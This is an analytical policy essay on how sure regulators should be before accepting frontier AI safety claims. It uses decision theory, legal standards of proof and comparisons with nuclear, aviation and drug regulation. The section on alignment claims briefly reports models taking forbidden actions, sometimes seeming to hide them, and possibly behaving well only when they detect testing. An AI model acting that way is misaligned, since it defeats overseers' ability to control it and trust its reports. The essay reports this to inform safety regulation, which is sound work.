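# Standards of Proof for Frontier AI Safety Claims and the Role of Fiduciary Duties

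## What does a regulator decide when a developer says a model is safe?

A frontier AI safety claim is a developer's statement that one of its most capable models, or a particular use of that model, is acceptably unlikely to cause a named harm. Developers make such claims when they train a model, use it internally or release it, and regulators must decide how much support a claim needs before they accept it. Often no regulator takes part. In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic decided on its own judgement not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, mainly because the model was so good at breaking into software.

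"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the group changes as models improve. Three harms dominate the debate about them. A model could help someone acquire a biological weapon. It could help criminals or hostile states attack the computer systems behind hospitals, banks and power grids. A sufficiently capable model could also escape its operators' control and cause large-scale damage without anyone directing it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss all three and call loss of control the more speculative concern. None of these harms has a long enough record of past cases for a regulator to estimate how often it occurs.

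### The Mythos decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an assessment published on 7 April, explains why the company gave the model only to selected partners for defensive work. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, a skill that could help defenders repair software but also help attackers break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the partner programme, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

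According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's written safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold the model back. The system card also rates the model's catastrophic risks as "low". Anthropic was therefore stricter than its own rules required, and it could have been less strict later without asking anyone.

Over the next three months the US government acted on its own views in several ways. Around the end of April officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to extend access to Mythos to roughly 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in the project, after what the company described as close collaboration with the government and others. On the same day President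 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public. Three days later the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government acted because Amazon had reported a way round the safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had known of the release in advance and had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). By 1 July the government had lifted the directive and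 Fable 5 was public again (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

The government did not publish the test that a model had to pass at any point in this sequence. The June order directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered". Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets this classified standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. That criticism is fair, but the designation determines only which models the government examines, not how good the evidence must be before a covered model is released. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the voluntary testing framework, which officials had finalised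 in August, was still unpublished.

### What a safety claim asserts

A regulator decides whether the model is safe enough or its risks have been adequately reduced. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) distinguishes this kind of normative statement from a descriptive one, such as that a model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in some test set. Most of the disagreement is about whether the score justifies the normative statement, because someone has to argue that the remaining 6% do not matter, or that the test set resembles what real attackers would try.

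Safety claims also differ in what they say about the model, and the difference determines what evidence could refute them.

An inability claim is a claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. Anthropic made one about Mythos Preview and new kinds of biological weapons, meaning ones that could do far more damage than past pandemics. It asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Every plan they produced had critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Such a claim fails if someone later gets the model to do the dangerous thing with better prompting or tools.

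In a safeguards claim, the developer accepts that the model may have a dangerous ability but argues that filters, monitoring and access rules will stop people from misusing it. Fable 5 is the clearest example. *Behold Mythos!*, a June newsletter article, explains that Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that catch requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Its safety depends on those filters, so the relevant evidence is how hard people have tried to get past them and whether they succeeded. Anthropic also moved from an inability claim to a safeguards claim for Mythos Preview. It found it "hard to be confident" whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon, so it relied on filters, which it judged sufficient to make the risk "very low but not negligible".

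An alignment claim holds that a model behaves as its developer intends even when it has the ability and opportunity to do otherwise. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, and rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also reported rare cases in which its models had taken clearly forbidden actions and, in still rarer cases, had seemed to hide them. One difficulty with such claims is that a model may behave well because it can tell that someone is testing it.

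### Threshold, burden, standard and doubt

Arguments about safety claims often confuse four things. The *risk threshold* is the level of harm, or the probability of harm, above which a rule forbids an activity. The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is insufficient. The *standard of proof* is how strongly the evidence must support the claim before the decision-maker accepts it. *Residual doubt* is the chance that the tests, or the argument based on them, have flaws nobody has noticed. *Residual risk*, by contrast, is the danger that remains after the safeguards are in place.

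A rule can set a strict risk threshold but a lax standard of proof, or the reverse. For example, a hypothetical Rule A might forbid release if the yearly chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack exceeds one in a million, but accept the developer's best estimate of that chance if the estimate is more likely right than wrong. Rule B might set the limit at one in a thousand, but require the regulator to be 99% sure that the risk is below it after outsiders have repeated the tests.

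Suppose a developer puts its model's risk at one in two million, but there is a 30% chance that its tests missed an ability that makes the true risk one in 200. The model passes Rule A because the estimate is probably right, but fails Rule B because there is a 30% chance that the risk is over the limit. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk is about one in 670, some 3,000 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the tests missed something. A second model, which outsiders have examined so thoroughly that they are 99.5% sure its risk is close to one in 5,000, passes Rule B and fails Rule A. Most people would rather live with the second model, even though Rule A sounds stricter.

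The risk threshold for American airliners is that the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That number is meaningful because engineers have long experience of how aircraft parts fail. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable, and that a numerical limit may give companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safety measures.

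Residual doubt is particularly hard to reduce for a general-purpose model. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes safety as a problem of showing absence, in which the developer has to justify the belief that something will not happen, under conditions that tests may not have covered. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests gives comprehensive assurance, because people can give such a model practically any input. He proposes requiring stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and less reversible. Developers run into the problem too. Anthropic admitted that oversights it found late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

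The June dispute over Fable 5 involved all four matters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* challenged the standard of proof, complaining that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a single narrow way round the safeguards. It also challenged the threshold, arguing that Fable's risks were comparable to those of models already on the market. The letter that imposed the controls gave no details of the government's concern, so in practice the company bore the burden of showing why the model should come back. There was also residual doubt, because no tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly, but Anthropic thought it likely that someone eventually would. Axios quoted a person familiar with the government's thinking who saw the company as "overly confident". Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe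 releases, but through a clear statutory process.

A regulator can raise the standard of proof without taking on the power to license. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after the Mythos announcement, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, rejects a licensing agency because it would concentrate too much power. He proposes private bodies that inspect developers and check their claims about safeguards. The developer would still decide on release, but would no longer be the only judge of its own evidence.

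### The legal ladder of proof

Courts have used graded standards of proof for centuries, and American courts have three main ones. Most civil suits are decided on the *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. *Clear and convincing evidence* means the claim is highly probable, and American courts require it before, for instance, the state can end a parent's rights over a child. Criminal conviction requires proof *beyond a reasonable doubt*. Judges avoid putting percentages on these standards, though commentators often suggest something over 50%, around 75%, and 90% or more. The higher standards exist because some mistakes are worse than others. Prosecutors have to prove more when the legal system would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one.

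That reasoning applies quite well to AI. If wrongly approving a model could kill thousands of people and wrongly refusing one would cost a company some months of sales, a regulator has grounds to ask for more than "probably safe".

Legal standards of proof carry over imperfectly to safety claims because courts mostly apply them to past facts, such as whether a defendant signed a contract, and a witness may have seen what happened. A safety claim is a forecast of what millions of users, some of them hostile, will manage to do with a model over the coming months. It is also usually a claim about probability, so a regulator has to decide both how much risk is acceptable and how confident it must be that the risk is below that level. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" has no clear meaning for a model until someone specifies what must be proved, such as that the harm will never occur or that its yearly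 chance is below one in ten thousand.

Courts sometimes rule on forecasts. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence to confine a mentally ill person whom the state considered dangerous. It chose not to set a higher standard partly because psychiatric judgement is so uncertain that the justices doubted a state could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that somebody is likely to be dangerous. If no honest expert could meet the standard, the state would lose every case. The same concern applies to any demand that an AI developer prove safety for certain.

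### An invented case

The following hypothetical case also appears in later sections. A developer has trained a new general-purpose model and wants to release it to the public. It recruited volunteers with no training in biology and gave them written planning exercises that stand in for the steps of making a known biological weapon. Half of them used the model and half used an ordinary search engine. Both groups did equally badly. Specialists the company hired to push the model further also found nothing that would help a novice. The developer concludes that the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and proposes to release it without special safeguards for biology.

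This is an inability claim, and a bolder one than Anthropic was willing to make about Mythos Preview. Vishwarupe and colleagues include a near-identical statement among their examples of frontier safety claims, that outside testers found the model gave no added help with such weapons above the threshold. They note that developers almost never publish the test protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold.

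| Matter to settle | Question in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Risk threshold | How much extra chance of a biological attack is too much? |
| Burden of proof | If the tests are inconclusive, does the model go out or stay in? |
| Standard of proof | How sure must the regulator be that the model is below the threshold? |
| Residual doubt | Could the volunteers have been too few, the exercises too easy to fail, or the model holding back? |

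The regulator has four broad options for how much to ask for. It could insist on certainty and refuse release until the developer has shown that the model cannot give a novice such help. It could ask for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and accept the claim once its confidence in that argument reaches a stated level. It could borrow the evidence thresholds that regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants or medicines already use, and ask whether volunteer trials of this kind would meet any of them. Or it could impose duties of loyalty, care and candour on the developer, like those a trustee owes to a beneficiary. The company would then have to disclose unfavourable test results without being asked, and the regulator could rely partly on its word.

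## How sure should a regulator be?

Courts ask for stronger proof when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and a short calculation turns that idea into a percentage for the invented case. There, the regulator could mistakenly allow the release of a dangerous model or block a safe one.

Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, meaning here that it could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Let *L* be the loss society can expect from releasing a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit society forgoes by withholding a safe one. Release carries an average loss of *p* × *L*, and withholding carries an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Release is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is the smaller of the two, which rearranges to:

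*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The regulator's confidence that the model is safe must exceed the remainder, *L* / (*B* + *L*).

| Cost of releasing a dangerous model, compared with withholding a safe one | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Confidence in safety required |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times as high | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 times as high | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.1% | 99.9% |

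If wrongly accepting a safety claim is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, a regulator that wants to minimize expected harm should accept claims that are more likely true than not, which is the civil standard of proof. If wrongly accepting a claim is ten times as harmful, the regulator should be about 91% sure before accepting it, which is in the range that commentators associate with criminal conviction.

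The standard of proof should depend only on the ratio of possible harm to possible good, so high stakes alone do not justify a high standard. Louis Kaplow points out in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor does not change the balance between them. A model that could do enormous harm and equally enormous good would only have to be more likely safe than not.

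*L* is an average over all the possible outcomes of a release, and most people who could get help from a model with a weapon would never ask for it. If a dangerous model raised the chance of an attack by one in a thousand, and an attack would cost $10 trillion, *L* would be $10 billion. Kaplow also subtracts the benefits of the harmful activity. This matters here because a model that could help a terrorist would also help millions of other people with their work.

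### What a clean test result is worth

The developer in the invented case has a clean result from its volunteer trial. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that result should change the regulator's confidence.

Suppose the regulator's prior, its estimate before seeing any results, is that a model of this kind has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Of 10,000 such models, 500 would be dangerous and 9,500 safe. Assume that a safe model always passes the test. If a dangerous model passes 20% of the time, 100 dangerous models pass along with the 9,500 safe ones, so a model that passes still has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model passes 90% of the time, 450 pass and the chance is about 4.5%, hardly lower than before the test. Both figures exceed the 0.1% limit that applies when *L* is 1,000 times *B*.

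The useful measure of a test is its likelihood ratio, which is how strongly the result supports one hypothesis over another (Kaplow 2024). A clean result on the better test is five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. On the weaker test the ratio is about 1.1. To lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 0.1%, the regulator needs a ratio of about 53, which means a test that fewer than one dangerous model in 50 would pass. Three of the better tests would be enough, with a combined ratio of 125, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Three trials that use the same exercises, or that a model can recognise as tests, provide little more evidence than one.

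It is hard to know which kind of test the developer ran. Both groups of volunteers did equally badly, which could mean that the model was useless to them or that the exercises were too hard for any help to make a difference. The developer could check by giving a third group a biology expert to consult. If that group also did badly, the trial could not have detected a dangerous model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that draws on more than 100 experts, that finding no risk does not imply that the risk is low. They note that flaws often escape testers, particularly those with limited access or resources.

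### From juries to licences

The American law professor John Kaplan set out this method in his 1968 article *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. Jurors compare the chance that the defendant is innocent times the harm of convicting an innocent person with the chance of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person. They convict only if convicting has the lower expected harm. With "safe" in place of "guilty" and "release" in place of "convict", Kaplan's rule is the formula above. *Session 13*, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the article, mentions the rival view that jurors should aim at the truth rather than the best outcome. That view is less persuasive for a regulator, who is making a forecast.

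Kaplow's objection is more serious. Kaplan's method takes the cases that reach the court as given, but people know the standard of proof before they act. A lower standard for liability deters more harmful conduct, but it also deters harmless conduct that a court might mistake for harmful, which Kaplow calls chilling. Kaplow finds that when the purpose of a decision is to influence behaviour beforehand, the best standard depends on almost entirely different factors from those behind the familiar legal standards.

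Kaplow makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as licences for drivers, doctors and nuclear plants. There the right standard comes close to simply weighing the two errors against each other. An examiner should be surer about someone who wants to drive a lorry full of hazardous chemicals than about someone who wants an ordinary licence. But many licensing decisions are mixed, because the prospect of refusal also affects what people invest in. He gives drug approval as an example, and in such cases he adds the two sets of costs and benefits together.

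A strict standard for approving AI models would have similarly mixed effects. Under the ten-to-one ratio, a developer whose models have a 5% prior probability of being dangerous already meets the 91% standard and has no reason to run a test. At 99.9%, it must either find a far better test or make the model less dangerous. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers filtered training data to keep models from learning about biological threats, so a strict standard might lower the prior. It might also lead a small company with a safe model to give up because it cannot afford the tests. Nobody has measured how large either effect would be for AI.

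Kaplow also suggests that a high standard protects people from abuse when the government has to prove its case. If the developer has to prove its case, a high standard instead gives officials with a grudge an easy reason to refuse.

### Starting figures that nobody agrees on

The 5% prior was an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Given that record, a regulator might set the prior for a more capable model at 50%. The developer might set it at 0.05%, arguing that making a weapon takes laboratory skills and materials that no chatbot supplies.

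| Chance of danger before the test | After a clean result on the weak test (a dangerous model passes 90% of the time) | After a clean result on the better test (a dangerous model passes 20% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.045% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 17% |

With a limit of 0.1%, the developer would release without any test and the sceptical regulator would refuse even after the better one.

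Kaplow thinks regulators would do harm by leaving priors out of licensing decisions just because priors make people uneasy, and compares this to a doctor reading a test result without asking how common the disease is. But Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, concluded that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of such calculations in trials, and that using them would conflict with other important values even if it made verdicts more accurate. A regulator should at least be wary of a figure like 99.9% when one of the inputs is a guess.

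The calculation is still useful without an agreed prior, because the regulator and the developer can debate the test separately. If they agree that a dangerous model would pass 20% of the time, a clean result meets the strictest limit only if the prior probability that the model is dangerous was below about 0.5%. The regulator can then ask the developer to defend a prior that low, which is a much narrower question than whether the model is safe.

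### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula compares release with withholding, but a regulator usually has other options, and they change the result. Take the $10 billion figure for *L*, and suppose that keeping the model off the market for a year would cost the public $2 billion in lost benefits. The limit is then one in six, so a model with a 5% chance of danger qualifies for release without a test. But the developer could also release the model with filters that block dangerous questions about biology. Suppose the filters hinder honest researchers, at a cost of $10 million. The choice is now between release with and without filters, so *B* is $10 million and *L* is 1,000 times as large. At a 1% chance of danger, leaving the filters off saves $10 million and costs $100 million on average. Filters that stopped only half the danger would still be worth having. These sums are invented, but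 they show how a cheap safeguard can justify a very strict standard for releasing a model without it.

That safeguard is much weaker if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then run it on their own machines. Users can remove the filters more easily, and the developer cannot recall the model. If people use the model only through the company's own servers, the company can switch it off, as Anthropic did for all users of Fable 5 in June.

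The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, much as an investor buys a financial option.

Delay is one such option, but it makes sense only if someone uses the time to run a test that could change the decision. Suppose, using the same figures, that the developer wants to publish the weights after only the weak test, with a 4.5% chance of danger remaining. That is below one in six, so the simple formula permits release, at an average loss of about $450 million. Two more months of testing would delay benefits worth, say, $100 million. If the new test were the better one, the average loss from danger would fall to about $90 million, so waiting would cost about $190 million in total, far less than immediate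 release. If the new test were as weak as the old one, the total would be about $510 million, more than the loss from immediate release.

Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. That includes the death of a patient whom an unused medical model could have saved. Sunstein distinguishes the value of staying flexible, which economists can price, from distinctive losses that nothing can replace. Deaths in a pandemic are surely losses of the second kind, but if a regulator treats them as infinitely bad, *L* becomes infinite and no evidence could ever justify a release.

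### Other people's risks and other companies' models

Adding up *B* and *L* hides who receives them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things" for the sake of AI's benefits, because people will do far more good than harm with it (Republic World, *Accept Some Bad Things*). He excludes "the really catastrophic risks", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. That exception matters because a pandemic would also reach people who do not use generative AI, who number an estimated 6.8 billion according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some of them would gain indirectly from AI, for instance through cheaper medicines, but nobody has asked them whether the exchange is fair.

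The division between winners and losers also distorts the developer's own decision. Bengio and colleagues note that many harms from AI fall on third parties and that legal liability for them is unclear. Suppose the company would earn $500 million if the model proves safe and expects to pay only $100 million of the damage if it proves dangerous. Release would be worthwhile for the company even if the chance of danger were 83%. The regulator, counting everyone's gains and losses, would refuse release if that chance were above one in six.

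The formula gives less weight than one might expect to the argument, common among developers, that holding a model back achieves nothing because a rival will release a similar one anyway. President Trump makes a national version of this argument, that new restrictions would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones. Suppose a rival will release an equally useful and dangerous model in a month. Withholding this one prevents a month of harm instead of a year's, but the public also loses only a month of benefits, because people will switch to the rival. *L* and *B* shrink in proportion, so the limit stays the same. The lost sales hurt the developer, but to the public they are mostly a transfer between companies.

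The argument is stronger if the developer's model is safer than the rival's and would draw users away from it, although people planning an attack would presumably stay with the dangerous one. Another problem is that small increases in risk add up. Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If ten successive releases each add a little risk to the one before, all ten can pass while the total grows well beyond what anyone would have accepted at the start.

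Rules that bind every developer would remove the excuse. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that countries have a rational interest in reaching an agreement, as they did over nuclear risks, because each wants the others to follow rules.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental regulators had to act on incomplete evidence long before AI companies existed, and their best-known answer is the precautionary principle. Its most quoted version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures.

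Sunstein (2002), a leading critic of the precautionary principle, calls weak versions like this one sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle*. This version also follows from the error-cost formula, since a 1% chance of danger was enough to justify filters in the invented case.

A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. Sunstein (2003) objects that this would paralyse regulators, because every option, including doing nothing, creates risks. For example, withholding Mythos Preview even from defenders would have left them without a tool for finding flaws in their own software. A regulator who looked only at the danger of release would miss that harm.

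Noah Sachs (2011), a law professor at the University of Richmond, defends the strong version of the precautionary principle and argues that it is concrete, using the main American chemicals statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act, as his example. Much of the dispute is about how much the proponent has to show. Many models will pass a rule that makes the developer supply the evidence but accepts 99% confidence. The strong principle is paralysing mainly when it also demands certainty, or when it ignores what is lost by refusing approval.

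Sunstein does think catastrophes deserve special treatment. He distinguishes risk, where regulators can put a probability on the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. For catastrophic harms under uncertainty, he suggests that regulators may do best to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is a reasonable approach to a danger like loss of control, for which any probability is close to a guess. It fits the invented case less well, because the developer can run trials and measure how often the trials miss real help. Where a regulator can narrow the range of *p*, ignoring that information would mean refusing every model that might conceivably contribute to a disaster.

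### The evidence dilemma

A regulator writing general rules for AI has the same problem on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. In the 2025 edition of their report, they added that a sudden leap in abilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk afterwards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes that passage in its analysis of a later bill. The analysis also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 message vetoing the state's AI safety bill, in which he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that he would not settle for a solution without an empirical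 analysis of where AI systems were heading.

The dilemma describes the difficulty well but does not settle whether to act early or wait, and the two risks are less evenly balanced than they look. Where no law restricts release, companies can release models while the regulator waits for evidence. A legislature can also repeal a bad rule, though often slowly, whereas nobody can recall published weights. These differences favour early measures that are cheap and easy to undo, but not an early ban, which could cost a great deal and which companies might avoid by moving abroad.

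Developers already hold some of the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, urges policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence for research. In the invented case, a reporting duty could make the developer disclose how many volunteers took part, how hard the exercises were and whether anyone had checked that the trial could detect real help. The regulator could then tell whether the remaining chance of danger was nearer 1% or 4.5%.

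## How do other high-risk industries decide that something is safe enough?

Safety rules for reactors, airliners, medicines, food ingredients and oil platforms almost never require certainty. They generally put the burden of proof on the company, but they word the standard differently, and only some attach a number to it.

### Nuclear power in the United States

In the United States, a nuclear reactor needs an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of operating license*, the NRC can issue one only after finding "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. The governing statute uses the term "adequate protection", and the US Supreme Court held in 1961 that the regulator must make a positive finding of it before a reactor operates, so a reactor cannot run if the evidence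 is inconclusive.

Neither phrase contains a number. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a question-and-answer report by NRC staff, that calculated risk is only one input to the NRC's decisions, alongside design, construction, maintenance and compliance with the rules. The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the neighbours' existing risk of sudden death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer.

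Those effects are hard to calculate, so staff use two stand-ins. Core damage frequency is how often an accident would badly damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency is how often radioactive material would escape before people nearby could take protective action. In its Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to existing plants, the NRC looks for core damage less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and a large early release less than once in 100,000. A hundred reactors at the first limit would average one core-damage accident a century.

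The guide also limits how much risk any one change may add. The NRC would not normally consider a change that raised core damage frequency by more than one in 100,000, however safe the plant already was. It considers an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 only if the plant's total core damage frequency stays under the overall limit, and the guide provides for tracking cumulative changes. An AI developer that judges each new model only by its marginal risk has no such limit on total risk.

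Engineers calculate these frequencies through probabilistic risk assessment, which the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes step by step. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. Then they trace the combinations of failed pumps, failed valves and human mistakes that would lead from each event to core damage. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the backup cooling fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, that sequence damages the core once in a million years. The engineers then add up the frequencies of all such sequences.

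Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives three reasons why the estimate of total risk may be wrong. Analysts may have poor figures for how often parts fail, model the plant's behaviour badly, or leave something out, such as the effect of how well an organisation performs. An AI regulator would call this last problem residual doubt, and the NRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to measure. The NRC treats its own limits as "indicative values only".

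After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan in 2011, critics complained that serious accidents had happened far more often than such calculations implied. Siu and colleagues report that estimates from the world's accident record range from one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500, while American plants' own calculations range from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000. They reasonably reply that the worldwide estimates treat all reactors as identical and ignore improvements made over the years. The American record contains one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250. Even the American fleet, the largest in the world, has not run long enough to show whether it meets the limit, so the regulator has to rely on the calculation.

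The calculation also misses what went wrong inside Japanese institutions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. The NRC says nobody can yet quantify this kind of weakness.

### Airliners

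American rules require airliner manufacturers to show that every catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft's systems is "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour, which regulators derived from accident records. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate for system failures among them, which left one in a billion for each.

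The FAA revised the rule in August 2024. Under the new version, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. The rule also covers hidden faults, which can go unnoticed until a second failure makes them deadly. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further backup is impractical and that the chance of the hidden fault being present is at most one in 1,000.

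No aircraft manufacturer can fly a new design for a billion hours before selling it, so the evidence for its safety is mostly analysis. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, break safety assurance into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment the system will work in and state what the system must do. They search for hazards, write safety requirements to address them, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. They then specify how the system works, verify that the finished product meets the specification and the safety requirements, and assemble the whole argument for the regulator. Throughout, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe the system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A risk threshold, such as one failure in a billion hours, applies to the first, and a standard of proof,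 such as 95% confidence, applies to the second.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that most resembles testing, although its methods are fairly elementary. They trace all modern failures to the earlier check on the safety requirements, when engineers missed a hazard or underestimated it. They cite the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor, as an egregious example. This is a warning for AI developers, who put much of their effort into testing models against hazards they have already thought of.

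### Medicines and food additives

Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a new drug works. Congress added this requirement after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. The company developing the drug must also show that it is safe for its intended use. The company pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

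For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials before approving a drug. A 1997 law let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, and in February 2026 the agency's leaders wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that this would become the default. By convention, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of passing a trial, so its chance of passing two independent trials is one in 1,600. If an effective drug passes each trial 90% of the time, one success gives a likelihood ratio of 36 and two give almost 1,300. The regulator in the invented case needed a ratio of about 53 to bring a 5% chance of danger down to 0.1%.

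Approval trials are usually too small or too short to reveal rare or slow harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after millions of people had taken it, because a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Drug regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval and can change their minds.

The developer's volunteer trial in the invented case looks a little like a drug trial, since half the volunteers worked without the model. But a drug company usually wants to find an effect, while the AI developer wants to find none. A badly run trial makes an effect harder to find, which hurts the drug company and helps the AI developer. Drug regulators face the same problem in trials designed to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, because a crude trial can miss a real difference between the two.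 They look for proof that the trial could have detected a difference, for instance by adding a placebo group. The expert-assisted third group suggested earlier would serve the same purpose in the AI trial.

FDA regulations define a food additive as "safe" if there is a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that it is not harmful under its intended conditions of use. The FDA does not require complete certainty of absolute harmlessness, which it says science cannot establish. The company must supply the evidence, chiefly feeding studies in animals. The FDA normally allows people no more than a hundredth of the highest dose that did the animals no harm, because people may be more sensitive than animals and some people more sensitive than others.

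An AI developer could build in a margin of the same kind. It could test the model without the safeguards it is sold with, give novice volunteers more time and expert coaching in how to question it, and see whether they still learned nothing useful. If they didn't, that would be stronger evidence that ordinary users wouldn't either. But there is no basis for choosing a factor of 100 for AI, because nobody knows how much more a model helps with a weapon as conditions improve.

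American food law also contains an absolute rule, the Delaney Clause, which bars any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. In January 2025 the FDA revoked approval of the dye Red No. 3 under the equivalent clause for colourings, because the dye had caused cancer in male rats. The FDA said the mechanism does not occur in humans, but the clause did not allow the agency to take that into account.

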